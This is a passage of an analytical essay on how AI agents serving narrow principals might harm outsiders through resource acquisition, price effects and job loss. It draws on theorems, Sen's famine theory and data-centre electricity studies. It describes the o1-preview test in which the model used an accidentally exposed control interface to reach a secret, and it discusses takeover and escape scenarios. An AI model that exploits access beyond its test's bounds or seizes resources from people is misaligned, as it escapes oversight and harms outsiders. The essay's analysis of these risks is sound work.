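By Theorem 1 in their paper, if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute that its objective leaves out ends up at its lower limit. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it a little, use the freed budget for something its objective does include, and get a better score.

This may not be so bad if the lower limits are comfortable. Theorem 2 identifies when it is bad, using the set of possible states of the world that are at least as good for the person as some chosen level. If this set is compact for every level, then optimising an incomplete objective eventually takes the person below any level you name, provided the lower limit on an omitted attribute is low enough. *Compact* means roughly that if you push the world too far in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. The guarantee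 holds only if the sets are compact. In the content example, the person's utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started, whichever pair of attributes the designer chooses.

All these attributes matter to one person, the robot's principal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work, so treating the omitted attributes as other people's welfare reinterprets their model. Theorem 1 still holds under this reinterpretation because its proof doesn't use the person's preferences. The proof needs only a shared budget and an objective that increases with each attribute it includes. Theorem 2 also holds mathematically, but "utility" now has to mean some total of everyone's welfare, which assumes that we can add welfare across people.

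The reinterpretation also changes who has a reason to correct the agent. In the original model, the robot's mistakes hurt the principal, who therefore wants to correct them, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular corrections can, under certain assumptions, keep the robot useful. If the losses fall on outsiders, the principals see an agent doing exactly what they want and have no reason to correct it, while the outsiders who are harmed cannot change its objective.

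### A worked example

Let $p$ stand for the principals' welfare and $o$ for the outsiders'. Neither can go below zero, and resources limit them so that

$$p^2 + o^2 \le 100$$

Both groups start at 7, for a total of 14. An agent that serves only the principals will raise $p$ as far as it can, to $p = 10$, which leaves $o = 0$. The principals gain 3, the outsiders lose 7, and the total falls to 10.

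| Principals | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 9.5 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

Most of the harm to outsiders comes from the principals' last gains. Moving the principals from 7 to 8 takes only 1 from the outsiders, but moving them from 9.5 to 10 takes everything the outsiders have left, about 3.1. An agent with even modest concern for outsiders would not make that last move, but an indifferent agent would, because its principals still gain half a unit.

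If a law guarantees outsiders a welfare of at least 3, the agent stops at about (9.5, 3), for a total of 12.5. The principals lose less than half a unit and the outsiders gain 3, but the outsiders get only the legal minimum. If the law guaranteed them 6, the agent would stop at (8, 6), and the total would be back at 14. Whoever sets the minimum is therefore deciding how well outsiders will live, perhaps without realising it, since people often think of a legal minimum as a protection for unusual cases.

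The total falls in this example because the limit is curved. If the limit were a straight line, $p + o \le 14$, the agent would go to (14, 0) and the total would not change. Outsiders would still lose everything, but the principals would gain exactly what they lost. The compactness condition of Theorem 2 also fails in this case, because one can make $p$ as large and $o$ as low as one likes without the total ever falling. So the prediction that outsiders end up at the floor is more robust than the prediction that everyone taken together ends up worse off.

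### When the principals have enough

Both models assume that the principals can always use more. In the Bit Universe, this means that there are plenty of 0s elsewhere. If only two of the home bits were 0, the agent could flip them with energy from two of the bits in *h* and would have no use for the other two.

This suggests building agents with limited goals. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposes systems whose demands for resources people could easily meet. In 1956, Herbert Simon described an agent that *satisfices*, meaning that it accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

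A limited goal protects others less than one would hope. Suppose the principals are fully satisfied at $p = 8$. The agent could then stop at (8, 6), but (8, 0) would suit it just as well. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specifications. Each check brings only a tiny benefit, but the agent continues as long as checking sacrifices nothing it cares about. A satisficing agent might also build a powerful maximiser to do the job, since that would probably be good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention this as a reason to doubt that satisficing is safe.

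Another reply is that developers would soon replace an agent that was content with little. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute republished from his Twitter posts, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers no one. He expects that OpenAI would call this a failure and build another AI. He thinks that training on hard problems produces systems that "go hard", and his example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1-preview. The model had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, but the software failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the software with an instruction to print the secret.

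This is good evidence of persistence but not of unlimited appetite, since the task ended once the model had the secret. Yudkowsky's commercial point seems stronger, at least for agents that work for companies. A company has little reason to want a purchasing agent that stops looking for savings once profits are comfortable, and it can replace one that does. Private individuals are also hard to satisfy. Bostrom observes that people usually accumulate far more than they need, and that much of this is about status. If status depends on having more than others, no amount would satisfy everyone.

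### Plenty elsewhere

The physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, sees no reason for AIs and humans to fight over resources, because humans can live only in a thin layer of air around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe. He expects AIs to leave Earth and "never look back", much as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley and has no wish to return.

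Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent has reason to take the resources here if it gains more from them than it uses to collect them, however much there is elsewhere. Each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, around 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. Soares points out in his later post that the agent can take both this energy and the asteroids. Tipler's own example of the Rift Valley also counts against him, because millions of people still live there and Kenya gets a large share of its electricity from the steam underneath it.

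Yudkowsky replies by comparing sunlight to money. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that had enclosed the Sun in solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which MIRI puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but his wealth alone will not lead him to do it.

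The reply is sound for an agent that can act everywhere at once. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model acts in every region at every step, so taking from one region never delays it in another. Real agents have limited money, machinery and attention. A mining company leaves poor ore in the ground as long as it has richer ore to dig. Abundance elsewhere can protect people for a long time, until the agent has used up everything more profitable or has grown enough to take it all at once. Bostrom expects the agent to grow that much, since he imagines spacecraft that build copies of themselves, so that one successful launch leads to all the rest. Plenty elsewhere often does protect people from a purchasing agent. If the region had ten chlorine distributors with full warehouses, the pool-supply company could have bought all it wanted without the town noticing.

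Christiano objects to the reply for a different reason. In a comment on Soares's post, he estimates that an AI that had taken over would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for keeping people alive, or for getting rid of them, would matter more than the resources. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on goals such as preserving the environment. Soares answered that the post was only about an AI that does not care at all. They therefore disagree more about whether a powerful AI would be indifferent than about how an indifferent one would behave. How much an AI would have to care about people to protect them is a separate question.

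Christiano also thinks the contest for resources would be most dangerous between AIs of similar power. An AI that is already in charge gains almost nothing by developing a few days faster, but when two AIs are fighting, a few days could decide which of them gets most of the resources, so neither can risk slowing down to avoid harming other people. Agents that serve rival principals could easily end up in such a fight, even if each is perfectly aligned with its own principal.

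### Agents that do not maximise

The agents in both models find and carry out the best possible strategy, which no real system can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model describes only what a limited agent would do if it could figure out how, not what it would actually discover.

Omohundro argues that agents will become more like maximisers over time. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could spend a fortune driving in circles, and others could exploit the inconsistency for money. An AI that can modify itself would want to remove such weaknesses, and he thinks it would end up maximising expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of such arguments, though he assumes maximisation in his own model. Bostrom concedes that an agent has little to gain by removing its inconsistencies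 if it never expects to meet anyone who could exploit them.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a more basic objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He distinguishes the claim that resources would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that language models have a good grasp of morality. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

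This is a serious objection to the prediction that AI systems will be indifferent to people. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that an indifferent agent would take what people live on, because such an agent lacks Thorstad's reasons for not robbing the bank. GPT-4o's answer suggests that developers can build in some concern for outsiders, but refusing a monstrous plan in conversation is a fairly easy test, and it is harder to refrain from quietly outbidding a waterworks, which does not look monstrous.

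Thorstad has a stronger case about *how much* an agent will take. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. An argument that AI will disempower humanity has to show that agents would seek resources to that extreme degree, and he finds that the best-known theorems do not. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to the states of a simple world, an optimal agent keeps its options open, which usually means avoiding being shut down. They conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad's counterexample replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. Dreamland contains so many options that, by the same counting argument,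 most agents should go there. If that conclusion seems implausible, then counting options is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts with randomly chosen desires and finds only certain biases, such as towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. Much of this dispute is about agents whose goals are unknown. We know a good deal about a narrowly aligned agent's goals, since it aims to serve particular people or companies, and most of them would like more money. But Thorstad's point about degree still applies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Theorem 2 guarantees that the agent takes something, but the stripped region in the Bit Universe depends on much stronger assumptions, including that burning a bit requires no resources and that nobody tries to stop the agent.

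### People who resist and people who are useful

People can resist by locking their doors, suing, going on strike, passing laws and fighting. Bostrom accepts that an agent may not find it worthwhile to seek more resources if it has no easy way to acquire them, or if its competitors are about as powerful as it is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise expect their agent to trade with people as long as it gains more by trading than by taking.

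Even weak resistance can help, just as a fee could stop an indifferent agent from buying the chlorine. In the worked example, taking the outsiders' last 3 units improves the principals' position by less than half a unit. If the outsiders could make the principals lose half a unit in the attempt, through lawsuits or broken machinery, the agent would leave those 3 units alone. Like the legal floor, this protection would fail if the agent found a way to take the units with smaller losses.

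The ability to resist can also make people a target. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that the first would find it easier to get rid of them than to guard against this. Christiano thinks that a very powerful AI could guard against it with negligible effort, but that a weaker one might kill many people because it could not be sure of controlling them. If he is right, the most dangerous time is while the two sides are still fairly evenly matched. In Tarsney's model, without knowing an agent's goals, we often cannot tell which of its options gives it more power, so we cannot predict its choice just from the fact that power is useful. We can predict more when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

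Finally, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's budget, every improvement in an omitted attribute uses up resources. This assumption is often false for outsiders. A company depends on its suppliers and customers, and it benefits when its workers are healthy. The chlorine distributors made money from the company's agent, which had good reason to keep them in business. Suppose that in the worked example the principals' welfare fell whenever the outsiders dropped below 4, because the outsiders were then too poor to buy anything or too ill to work. The agent would keep them at 4 even if no law required it to.

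That protection lasts only while the outsiders are useful. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, in a world where it gets the most digits by cooperating with people and promoting their welfare. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would immediately change its behaviour, although its goal and its attitude to people would stay the same.

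## How people are priced out of what they need

An agent can leave outsiders with too little, without taking anything that belongs to them, by buying scarce goods from willing sellers at prices outsiders can't afford. The danger is greatest where supply is fixed, as with land, or slow to grow, as with housing, water, electricity and computing power. An agent can double its bid for electricity in a second, but adding supply may require a power line that takes years to plan and build.

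### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 units of some necessity and nobody can make more. A hundred outsiders each earn 20 in wages and spend 10 of it on the good, and each needs 2 units to live. They own none of the supply. The principals of various AI agents together spend another 1,000 on it. The price settles where the money on offer buys exactly what there is:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{total spending}}{\text{supply}} = \frac{1{,}000 + 1{,}000}{1{,}000} = 2$$

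Each outsider has 10 to spend. At a price of 2 per unit, that buys 5 units, which is more than enough. Then AI makes the principals much richer, and they raise their spending to 9,000. This pushes the price up to 10 per unit, so each outsider can now buy only one. Nobody steals anything, wages stay the same and every sale is voluntary.

The outsiders would give up other things before they starved, but this would not save them. If each spent their whole wage of 20, the price would rise to 11 and each would get about 1.8 units.

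It would also be hard to say who was responsible. Suppose the 9,000 comes from 1,000 principals who spend 9 each. If one of them had stayed out of the market, each outsider would have had 1.0009 units instead of 1. An agent that checked whether its own purchase hurt anybody would find almost no harm.

Now let each outsider own 5 of the units. They can sell these at the market price, and they spend half of their whole income on the good, counting both wages and the value of what they own. If $p$ is the price, each has an income of $20 + 5p$, and the market clears when

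$$1{,}000p = 9{,}000 + 100 \times \tfrac{1}{2}(20 + 5p)$$

This gives a price of about 13.3, which is higher than before because the outsiders also have more money to bid with. Each of them still ends up with 3.25 units, less than the 6.25 they would have had if the principals had gone on spending 1,000. But they sold by choice, and they each have 43 left to spend on other things instead of 17.

They could also have kept all five units. Someone who owns the 2 units they need, and has no debts or taxes to pay, cannot be priced out however high the price goes. The outsiders would therefore be safe with 200 units, a fifth of the supply, as long as each owned 2. If half of them owned 10 units each and the rest owned nothing, the price and the average would stay the same, but those without property would get only 0.75 units each.

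| What outsiders own | Principals spend | Price | Units per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 2 | 5 |
| Nothing | 9,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 units each | 1,000 | 2.7 | 6.25 |
| 5 units each | 9,000 | 13.3 | 3.25 |
| 10 units each for half, nothing for the rest | 9,000 | 13.3 | 5.75 or 0.75 |

Wages are 20 in every row, and ownership determines who lives. The price alone predicts survival poorly, since outsiders die at a price of 10 in one row and live comfortably at 13.3 in another.

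### Entitlement

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen used the same reasoning to explain famines. He observed that some people can starve even when there is enough food for everyone. Whether a person can get food depends on their *entitlement*, the goods they can lawfully command by owning, producing, working or trading. For example, a man may own a loaf because he bought it with money from selling an umbrella, which he made with bamboo from land he inherited. Sen is describing what the law will enforce and does not claim that it is fair.

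For somebody who lives by selling one thing, the most food they can get is

$$F = \frac{q \times p}{p_f}$$

where $q$ is how much they sell, $p$ is the price they get for it and $p_f$ is the price of food. A labourer sells days of work and a barber sells haircuts. Either can starve because they sell less, because they earn less for it (falling wages are a subject of their own) or because food gets dearer. Sen points out that food can get dearer with no change in supply, if other groups become richer and buy more of it.

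People who grow their own food are less exposed to a rise in its price. A share-cropper, who farms someone else's land for a share of the crop, may be as poor as a labourer on a fixed cash wage, and in ordinary times the labourer's income seems safer. But when the price of rice triples, the share-cropper can still eat his share of the crop, while the labourer's wage buys only a third as much rice as before.

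### Bengal, 1943

Sen's best-known case is the famine in Bengal, then under British rule. The official inquiry put the deaths at about 1.5 million, but Sen argues that the inquiry's own method gives about 3 million. Japan had captured Burma in 1942 and cut off rice imports from there. That October, a cyclone, followed by floods and a fungus, damaged the main winter crop. The inquiry concluded that the famine's primary cause was a serious shortage of rice.

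Sen added up the harvests and imports and found that the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. It was 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. When he included wheat and allowed for population growth, he still found about 9% more grain per person than in 1941.

Demand had changed much more. The government was building for the war on an unprecedented scale and paying for much of it by printing money. Soldiers, construction workers and people in war industries had more to spend. Employers and the authorities in Calcutta also guaranteed food to more than a million employees and their families. The wholesale price of rice rose from about 14 rupees per maund (82 pounds) in December 1942 to 37 in August 1943.

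Farm labourers gained little from the boom. Sen found wage records from a farm and a dairy in Birbhum district, where daily pay rose by 35% between December 1941 and May 1943. The price of rice rose so much more that a day's pay bought only about a quarter as much rice as before. Barbers could soon buy less than a fifth as much rice with what they charged for a haircut, partly because hungry people stop paying for haircuts. Fishermen also suffered because the authorities, under a military order, removed larger boats from the coast to keep them from the Japanese.

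In a survey of 386 villages, 9.6% of fishing families and 4.6% of farm labourers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with only 1.3% of peasant cultivators and share-croppers. The gap was wider in five villages in the Faridpur district, where 52% of labourers' families became destitute, compared with 18% of cultivators and share-croppers. This is roughly what we would expect from the worked example if we treat the share-croppers as the outsiders who own some of the good.

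Sen calls the Bengal famine of 1943 a "boom famine", but he attributes only part of it to richer buyers. From early 1943, farmers and traders also held back unusually large stocks, either out of fear or because they hoped for higher prices, and a ban on moving grain between provinces kept cheaper rice out. The law protected these stocks, and people died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state guarded.

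Many scholars doubt that supply was as good as Sen thought. *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency*, by the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, points out that even a normal harvest of 9 million tons gave an adult man fewer than 2,000 calories a day. In February 1943 a Bengal minister estimated the year's production at 6.9 million tons, against a need of 9.3 million. Officials in London and Delhi still insisted for months that the problem was hoarding, and the war cabinet used this as a reason to refuse substantial imports. When the Bengal government searched for large hoards, it found only about 100,000 tons, though such a search would miss many small ones.

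The agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick's simpler objection is that no group could have eaten so much extra food that millions of others starved. A newly prosperous soldier may eat twice as much rice as before, but not ten times as much. If Bowbrick is right, either people hoarded very large amounts of rice or there was less rice than Sen believed.

These criticisms seem strong enough that Bengal should not count as proof that richer buyers alone can cause a famine when supply is normal. They weaken Sen's account of who starved to a lesser degree. A shortage can cause starvation, as Sen accepts, but it does so by raising the price of food beyond what particular people can pay. A shortage by itself would not explain why labourers fared so much worse than share-croppers.

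Bowbrick's objection is also weaker for most of what AI agents' principals would buy. People can eat only so much, but a company has no similar limit on how much electricity, land or computing power it can use. In the worked example the principals go from 500 units to 900, which is much more plausible for electricity than for rice.

### When economists object to a price effect

Most economists would not call the worked example a market failure. They call a market *efficient* when nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The outsiders get one unit each and die, but giving them a second unit would mean taking it from a principal who paid 10 for it. The market is therefore efficient, as it was at the old price. By the standard theorem, competitive markets are efficient, but efficiency doesn't guarantee that everyone survives.

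There are good reasons not to treat every price effect as a wrong. A new bakery takes customers from the old one, but if it had to compensate the old one, few people would open bakeries. When a price rises, the sellers' gains also cancel out the buyers' losses, as they did with the chlorine, but only if a dollar counts the same whoever has it. A starving person who has only $20 cannot offer more than that for the food that would save them, so their life can never count for more than $20 in a calculation based on what people will pay.

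In *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954), the economist Tibor Scitovsky accepted that price effects do not reduce efficiency in a competitive market in equilibrium, but thought that they matter a great deal for investment. Today's prices reflect the economy as it is, while someone deciding whether to build a power station needs to know what it will be like in ten years. If a hundred companies are each planning a data centre, today's electricity price does not reflect the effect of their combined future demand. Power companies may build too little, or build for data centres that never open.

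*Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986), by Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz, challenges the usual defence of price effects, which assumes that people can insure against any risk and borrow against any future income. Famine victims can't do this, and Sen notes that people without property to pledge can rarely borrow much. Suppose a labourer could have repaid the price of a few months' rice, with interest, after the next harvest. A loan would have saved his life and earned the lender a profit, but nobody offered one because no lender could be sure of being repaid.

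When markets like these are missing, a price rise hurts people who cannot spread the loss over time or share it with others, and the sellers' gain no longer offsets that loss, even if we count only efficiency. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that a government could then usually find taxes and subsidies that would make some people better off and nobody worse off. Since every real economy lacks some of these markets, price effects can cause inefficiency almost anywhere. The theorem does not measure how large the inefficiency is, and a real government may not know enough to find the right tax.

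The idea of social alignment is therefore ambiguous. Korinek and Balwit describe it both as taking account of everybody's welfare and as internalising externalities, meaning that the agent treats the costs to others as its own. If "externalities" covers only the effects that make a market inefficient, an agent could internalise all of them and still outbid people for their food. An agent that took account of everybody's welfare would have to consider the people it outbid.

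### Why prices may come down again

High prices encourage people to produce more. If suppliers in the worked example doubled their output to 2,000 units, the price would fall to 5 and each outsider would get the 2 units they need. Suppliers would have to produce 5,000 units for each outsider to get back the 5 they started with. Such increases are quite possible for many goods over a decade or two, but people cannot wait that long for food, and nobody can produce more land in the centre of a city.

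The extra 8,000 that the principals spend goes to the sellers. If those sellers are outsiders, they become much richer, as the chlorine distributors did, and may then hire people or pay more tax. Outsiders with nothing to sell benefit only if some of this money reaches them.

If AI makes most things cheaper, that will help the outsiders, but to get them enough of the necessity, AI would have to increase its supply or reduce how much of it people need, for example with better crops or better-insulated houses. Even if AI made everything else free and the outsiders spent all their wages on the necessity, they would still get only the 1.8 units from the earlier calculation.

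*Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)*, a forum essay, is much more optimistic. It argues that if AI systems can outcompete us economically, that means they will make us enormously rich. As long as property rights hold, it says, people will always have a comparative advantage in something they can sell. Even if AI systems came to own all the capital, the essay predicts that people would be better off than they are now, because voluntary trade makes people richer.

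Voluntary trade normally benefits both traders, but the essay overlooks a third person who wanted to buy the same thing. In the worked example, every trade is voluntary and everyone respects property rights, but the outsiders who own nothing die. The essay's proposal for protecting people seems better than its argument. It would make "the future" the common property of humanity and charge AI systems for whatever part of it they use up. In effect, this would move everyone from the table rows where outsiders own nothing to those where each outsider owns a share.

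### Data centres and electricity bills

Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, buy electricity on the same grids as households, and their owners can usually pay more. They offer a real-world test of whether buyers who can pay more price others out of what they need. They are not evidence of how AI agents behave, because not all of their work is AI and mostly people and companies decide to build them.

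Data centres may have made electricity cheaper. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that a doubling of a state's data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024. Much of an electricity bill pays for power stations and wires, which cost about the same however much people use them, so a large new customer reduces the share that others pay. Lasting demand also leads companies to build new power stations, which have tended to be cheaper than the old ones.

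A simple comparison between states would not prove this, because companies may choose to build where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used a map of the interstate highways the US government planned in 1947. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which tend to follow these highways, but the old plan should have no other effect on today's electricity prices after accounting for population and income. The true fall could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%, and the estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large. A simpler comparison within states shows almost no effect. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, the power industry's research institute.

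Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) compared US counties in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* and concluded the opposite, that data centres push electricity prices up. An early version of the paper found this over every period examined, from 1995 up to 2020, while a revised version with a different method found that the increase appears only later. The two teams could both be right if prices rise near the data centres while the state average falls, but this is only a guess, because the studies also differ in their methods and years.

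The effect of data centres on electricity bills changes in 2025, at least in PJM, the grid that serves about 65 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. Customers bear the cost, so when data centres push up the auction price, everyone pays more. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent monitor, attributes $29.4 billion of these charges over the last four auctions, or 46% of the total, to data centres.

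In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour. The monitor calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without the data centres' effect on the auctions, which means the data centres raised the cost by about 11%. Utility Dive (2026) notes that this estimate leaves out any effect on the price of the electricity itself or on the cost of power lines. The estimate also includes the effect of *forecast* demand, so customers are already paying for some data centres that have not been built and may never be.

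Analysts disagree about how much of the increase data centres caused. In one year the total cost of the auction jumped from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* attributes nearly two thirds of the jump to data centres. The consultancy E3 attributes about half of the price increase to growth in demand of all kinds, and the rest to causes such as power station closures and changes to the auction's rules. E3 also found no evidence that households in Virginia had subsidised data centres in the past.

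High prices have not brought in enough new supply, though by now they should have brought in more. The latest PJM auction fell 6.8 gigawatts short of what the grid needs to be reliable, the third shortfall in a row (Carrier Management, 2026). PJM expects its summer peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) blame obstacles outside the market for slowing new construction. Watten and colleagues had warned that their result could reverse under such conditions, citing a backlog of gas turbine orders, a scarcity of transformers and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects.

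So the studies may conflict less than they seem to. The evidence is consistent with a grid that absorbed new customers cheaply while it had room to grow, then began to resemble the worked example once demand grew faster than construction. Nationally, the change is still modest. *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (Storrow, 2026) reports that retail electricity prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025. Data centres caused only some of that.

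Forecasts for the next few years are higher. Axios' *Data centers will cause higher electricity prices, study finds* (2025) reported a university estimate that data centres would raise bills by an average of 8% nationally by 2030, and by as much as 25% in northern Virginia. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modelled what would happen in Texas if companies built all 371 data centres they had announced, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in summer, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. With weather from other recent years, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

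About two thirds of the Texas increase would come from data centres raising the wholesale price that everyone pays, and the remaining third would pay for new power lines. If companies could build gas power stations next to the data centres, the increase would fall to 0.92 cents. Even the full increase is far smaller than the fivefold rise in the worked example. Most American households could afford it, though it would be harder for those who already struggle to pay their bills.

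### Memory, homes and land

The shortage was sharper for computer memory than for electricity. A few companies make nearly all of it, and a new factory takes years to build. In late 2025 these companies moved production towards the memory that AI chips use, and the price of ordinary memory for laptops and phones rose steeply. In December 2025 Micron, one of the largest, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply bigger customers. People can live without a laptop upgrade, but the sequence was the same as in the worked example: richer buyers wanted more, supply grew slowly, and everyone else paid more.

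House prices also rise near data centres. In the research that Brookings summarises, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared places that got their first large data centre with places where a company had announced one and then cancelled it. Home prices rose by 2% to 5%, wages did not change, and a typical county gained 100 to 200 jobs. Alvarez and colleagues also find lasting increases in house prices and greater use of the public water supply, but they are more positive about the benefits, finding that a county's total wages and incomes rise.

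There is less evidence about land. Sites in established markets such as Virginia, Phoenix and Chicago cost far more than sites in Iowa or Indiana, but Alvarez and colleagues attribute the difference to the good power supply and fibre connections that first attracted data centres. The difference therefore does not show how much the data centres themselves have added to the price.

A 5% rise in house prices is good news for a family that owns its home outright, apart from the property tax. A family that rents and whose wages have stayed the same will probably pay higher rent sooner or later, and need to save a larger deposit if they ever want to buy.

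## What happens to people whose work is no longer needed

In the worked example, outsiders bid against AI agents' principals for a necessity, and each outsider kept earning 20 however rich the principals became. In practice, AI could also cut the outsiders' wages. By Sen's formula, a labourer whose pay halves can buy half as much food, just as if the price of food had doubled.

When a company hands its bookkeeping to an AI agent, it no longer needs its bookkeepers, so it stops paying them and stops caring whether they are healthy, well trained or about to go on strike. It need not dislike them or give them any thought. Outsiders can lose influence this way as well as income, and influence may be harder to get back.

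### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with *comparative advantage*, an idea David Ricardo made famous in 1817. You have a comparative advantage in something if you give up less than your trading partner does to produce it. You can have one even if your partner is better than you at everything.

Suppose an AI-run workshop can make 100 shirts or 10 meals in an hour, and a person can make 1 shirt or 2 meals. The workshop gives up 10 shirts for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a shirt, so the person should do the cooking.

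Someone who doesn't trade might spend eight hours a day cooking and two sewing, and end up with 16 meals and 2 shirts. If a meal trades for 4 shirts, they can cook for all ten hours, keep 16 of the 20 meals and swap the other 4 for 16 shirts. The workshop gains too, since cooking those 4 meals itself would have meant making 40 fewer shirts. Any rate between half a shirt and 10 shirts per meal leaves both sides better off.

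The person's pay also has a ceiling. An hour of their cooking saves the workshop 12 minutes, so nobody will pay more for that hour than 12 minutes of workshop time costs. If workshop time costs $100 an hour, the ceiling is $20 an hour. If better chips and software bring workshop time down to $5 an hour, the ceiling falls to $1, even though the person's comparative advantage in cooking hasn't changed.

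Meals and shirts get cheaper too, so an hour's pay at the ceiling still buys 2 meals or 20 shirts. Someone who needed nothing else would be no worse off. But suppose they also rent a room for $30 a day. Ten hours' work used to pay $200 and now pays $10. Land does not get cheaper just because computers do, and its price may well rise.

Ricardo's argument compares trading with not trading. A person who owns a field, a kitchen and a sewing machine can always go back to feeding and clothing themselves, so they never have to accept a trade that leaves them poorer than that. Someone who owns none of these has nothing if they don't trade, so a trade can leave them better off and still not pay enough to keep them from starving.

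*On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post by Charles Dillon, makes a similar point about horses. People still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. No law of economics ensures that there will be enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that those jobs will pay above any particular level.

### The optimistic case

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that people could keep good jobs however capable AI becomes, because computing power is limited and its owners will use it where it earns most. That would leave other work to people, even if AI could do it better. In a repost two years later, Smith explained that he had only called this outcome possible, though many readers had taken it as a promise. He also accepts that having to outbid AI for land and electricity could be a problem for people.

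The essay *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* argues more confidently that everyone will grow richer as long as property rights hold. It claims there is no meaningful difference between an AI that perfectly serves its owner and AIs that compete to sell their services to people. It answers the fear of a world where others control all the wealth and power by saying that most people alive already know what that is like. This is a fair point about how well people can cope, but in the essay's comparison the competing AIs sell to human beings who "own all of the capital". People who own none of it would have to pay for those services out of their wages.

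Restrepo (2025) makes a stronger version of the optimistic case in *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He imagines moving a small group of workers into a zone without AGI, where they work as everyone did before it arrived. They would produce output worth what such workers earned before AGI, and the rest of the economy would lose output worth their current wages. A competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so the move cannot increase total output. Wages with AGI must therefore be at least as high, on average, as wages without it.

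This reasoning fails if anything other than computing power and human skill is scarce. If the zone also needs farmland, for example, it has to compete for it with the AGI economy. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, wages and rents together would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of humanity as a whole but not of a tenant, who owns no land, and the table of outsiders with and without property showed how much that can matter.

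### When AI can do every job

Restrepo's main results describe an economy where computing power grows without limit and AGI can do any kind of work, given enough of it. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which does not. Producing energy and delivering goods are probably bottlenecks. The arts and hospitality may be supplementary.

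AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work, because there are too few people to do it all. In the example of shirts and meals, people could no longer cook enough for everyone as workshops multiplied, so some workshops would start cooking too. The price of a meal would settle at 10 shirts, which is what it costs a workshop to produce a meal. It would stay there however rich the economy became, so human cooks could not get a better price.

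For a worker with skill $s$, the long-run wage in bottleneck work is

$$W(s) = A \times C(s)$$

where $C(s)$ is the computing power needed to replace the worker in the task that is hardest to automate, and $A$ is what one unit of computing power produces. People in supplementary work earn less than this. If they earned more, it would pay to automate their jobs.

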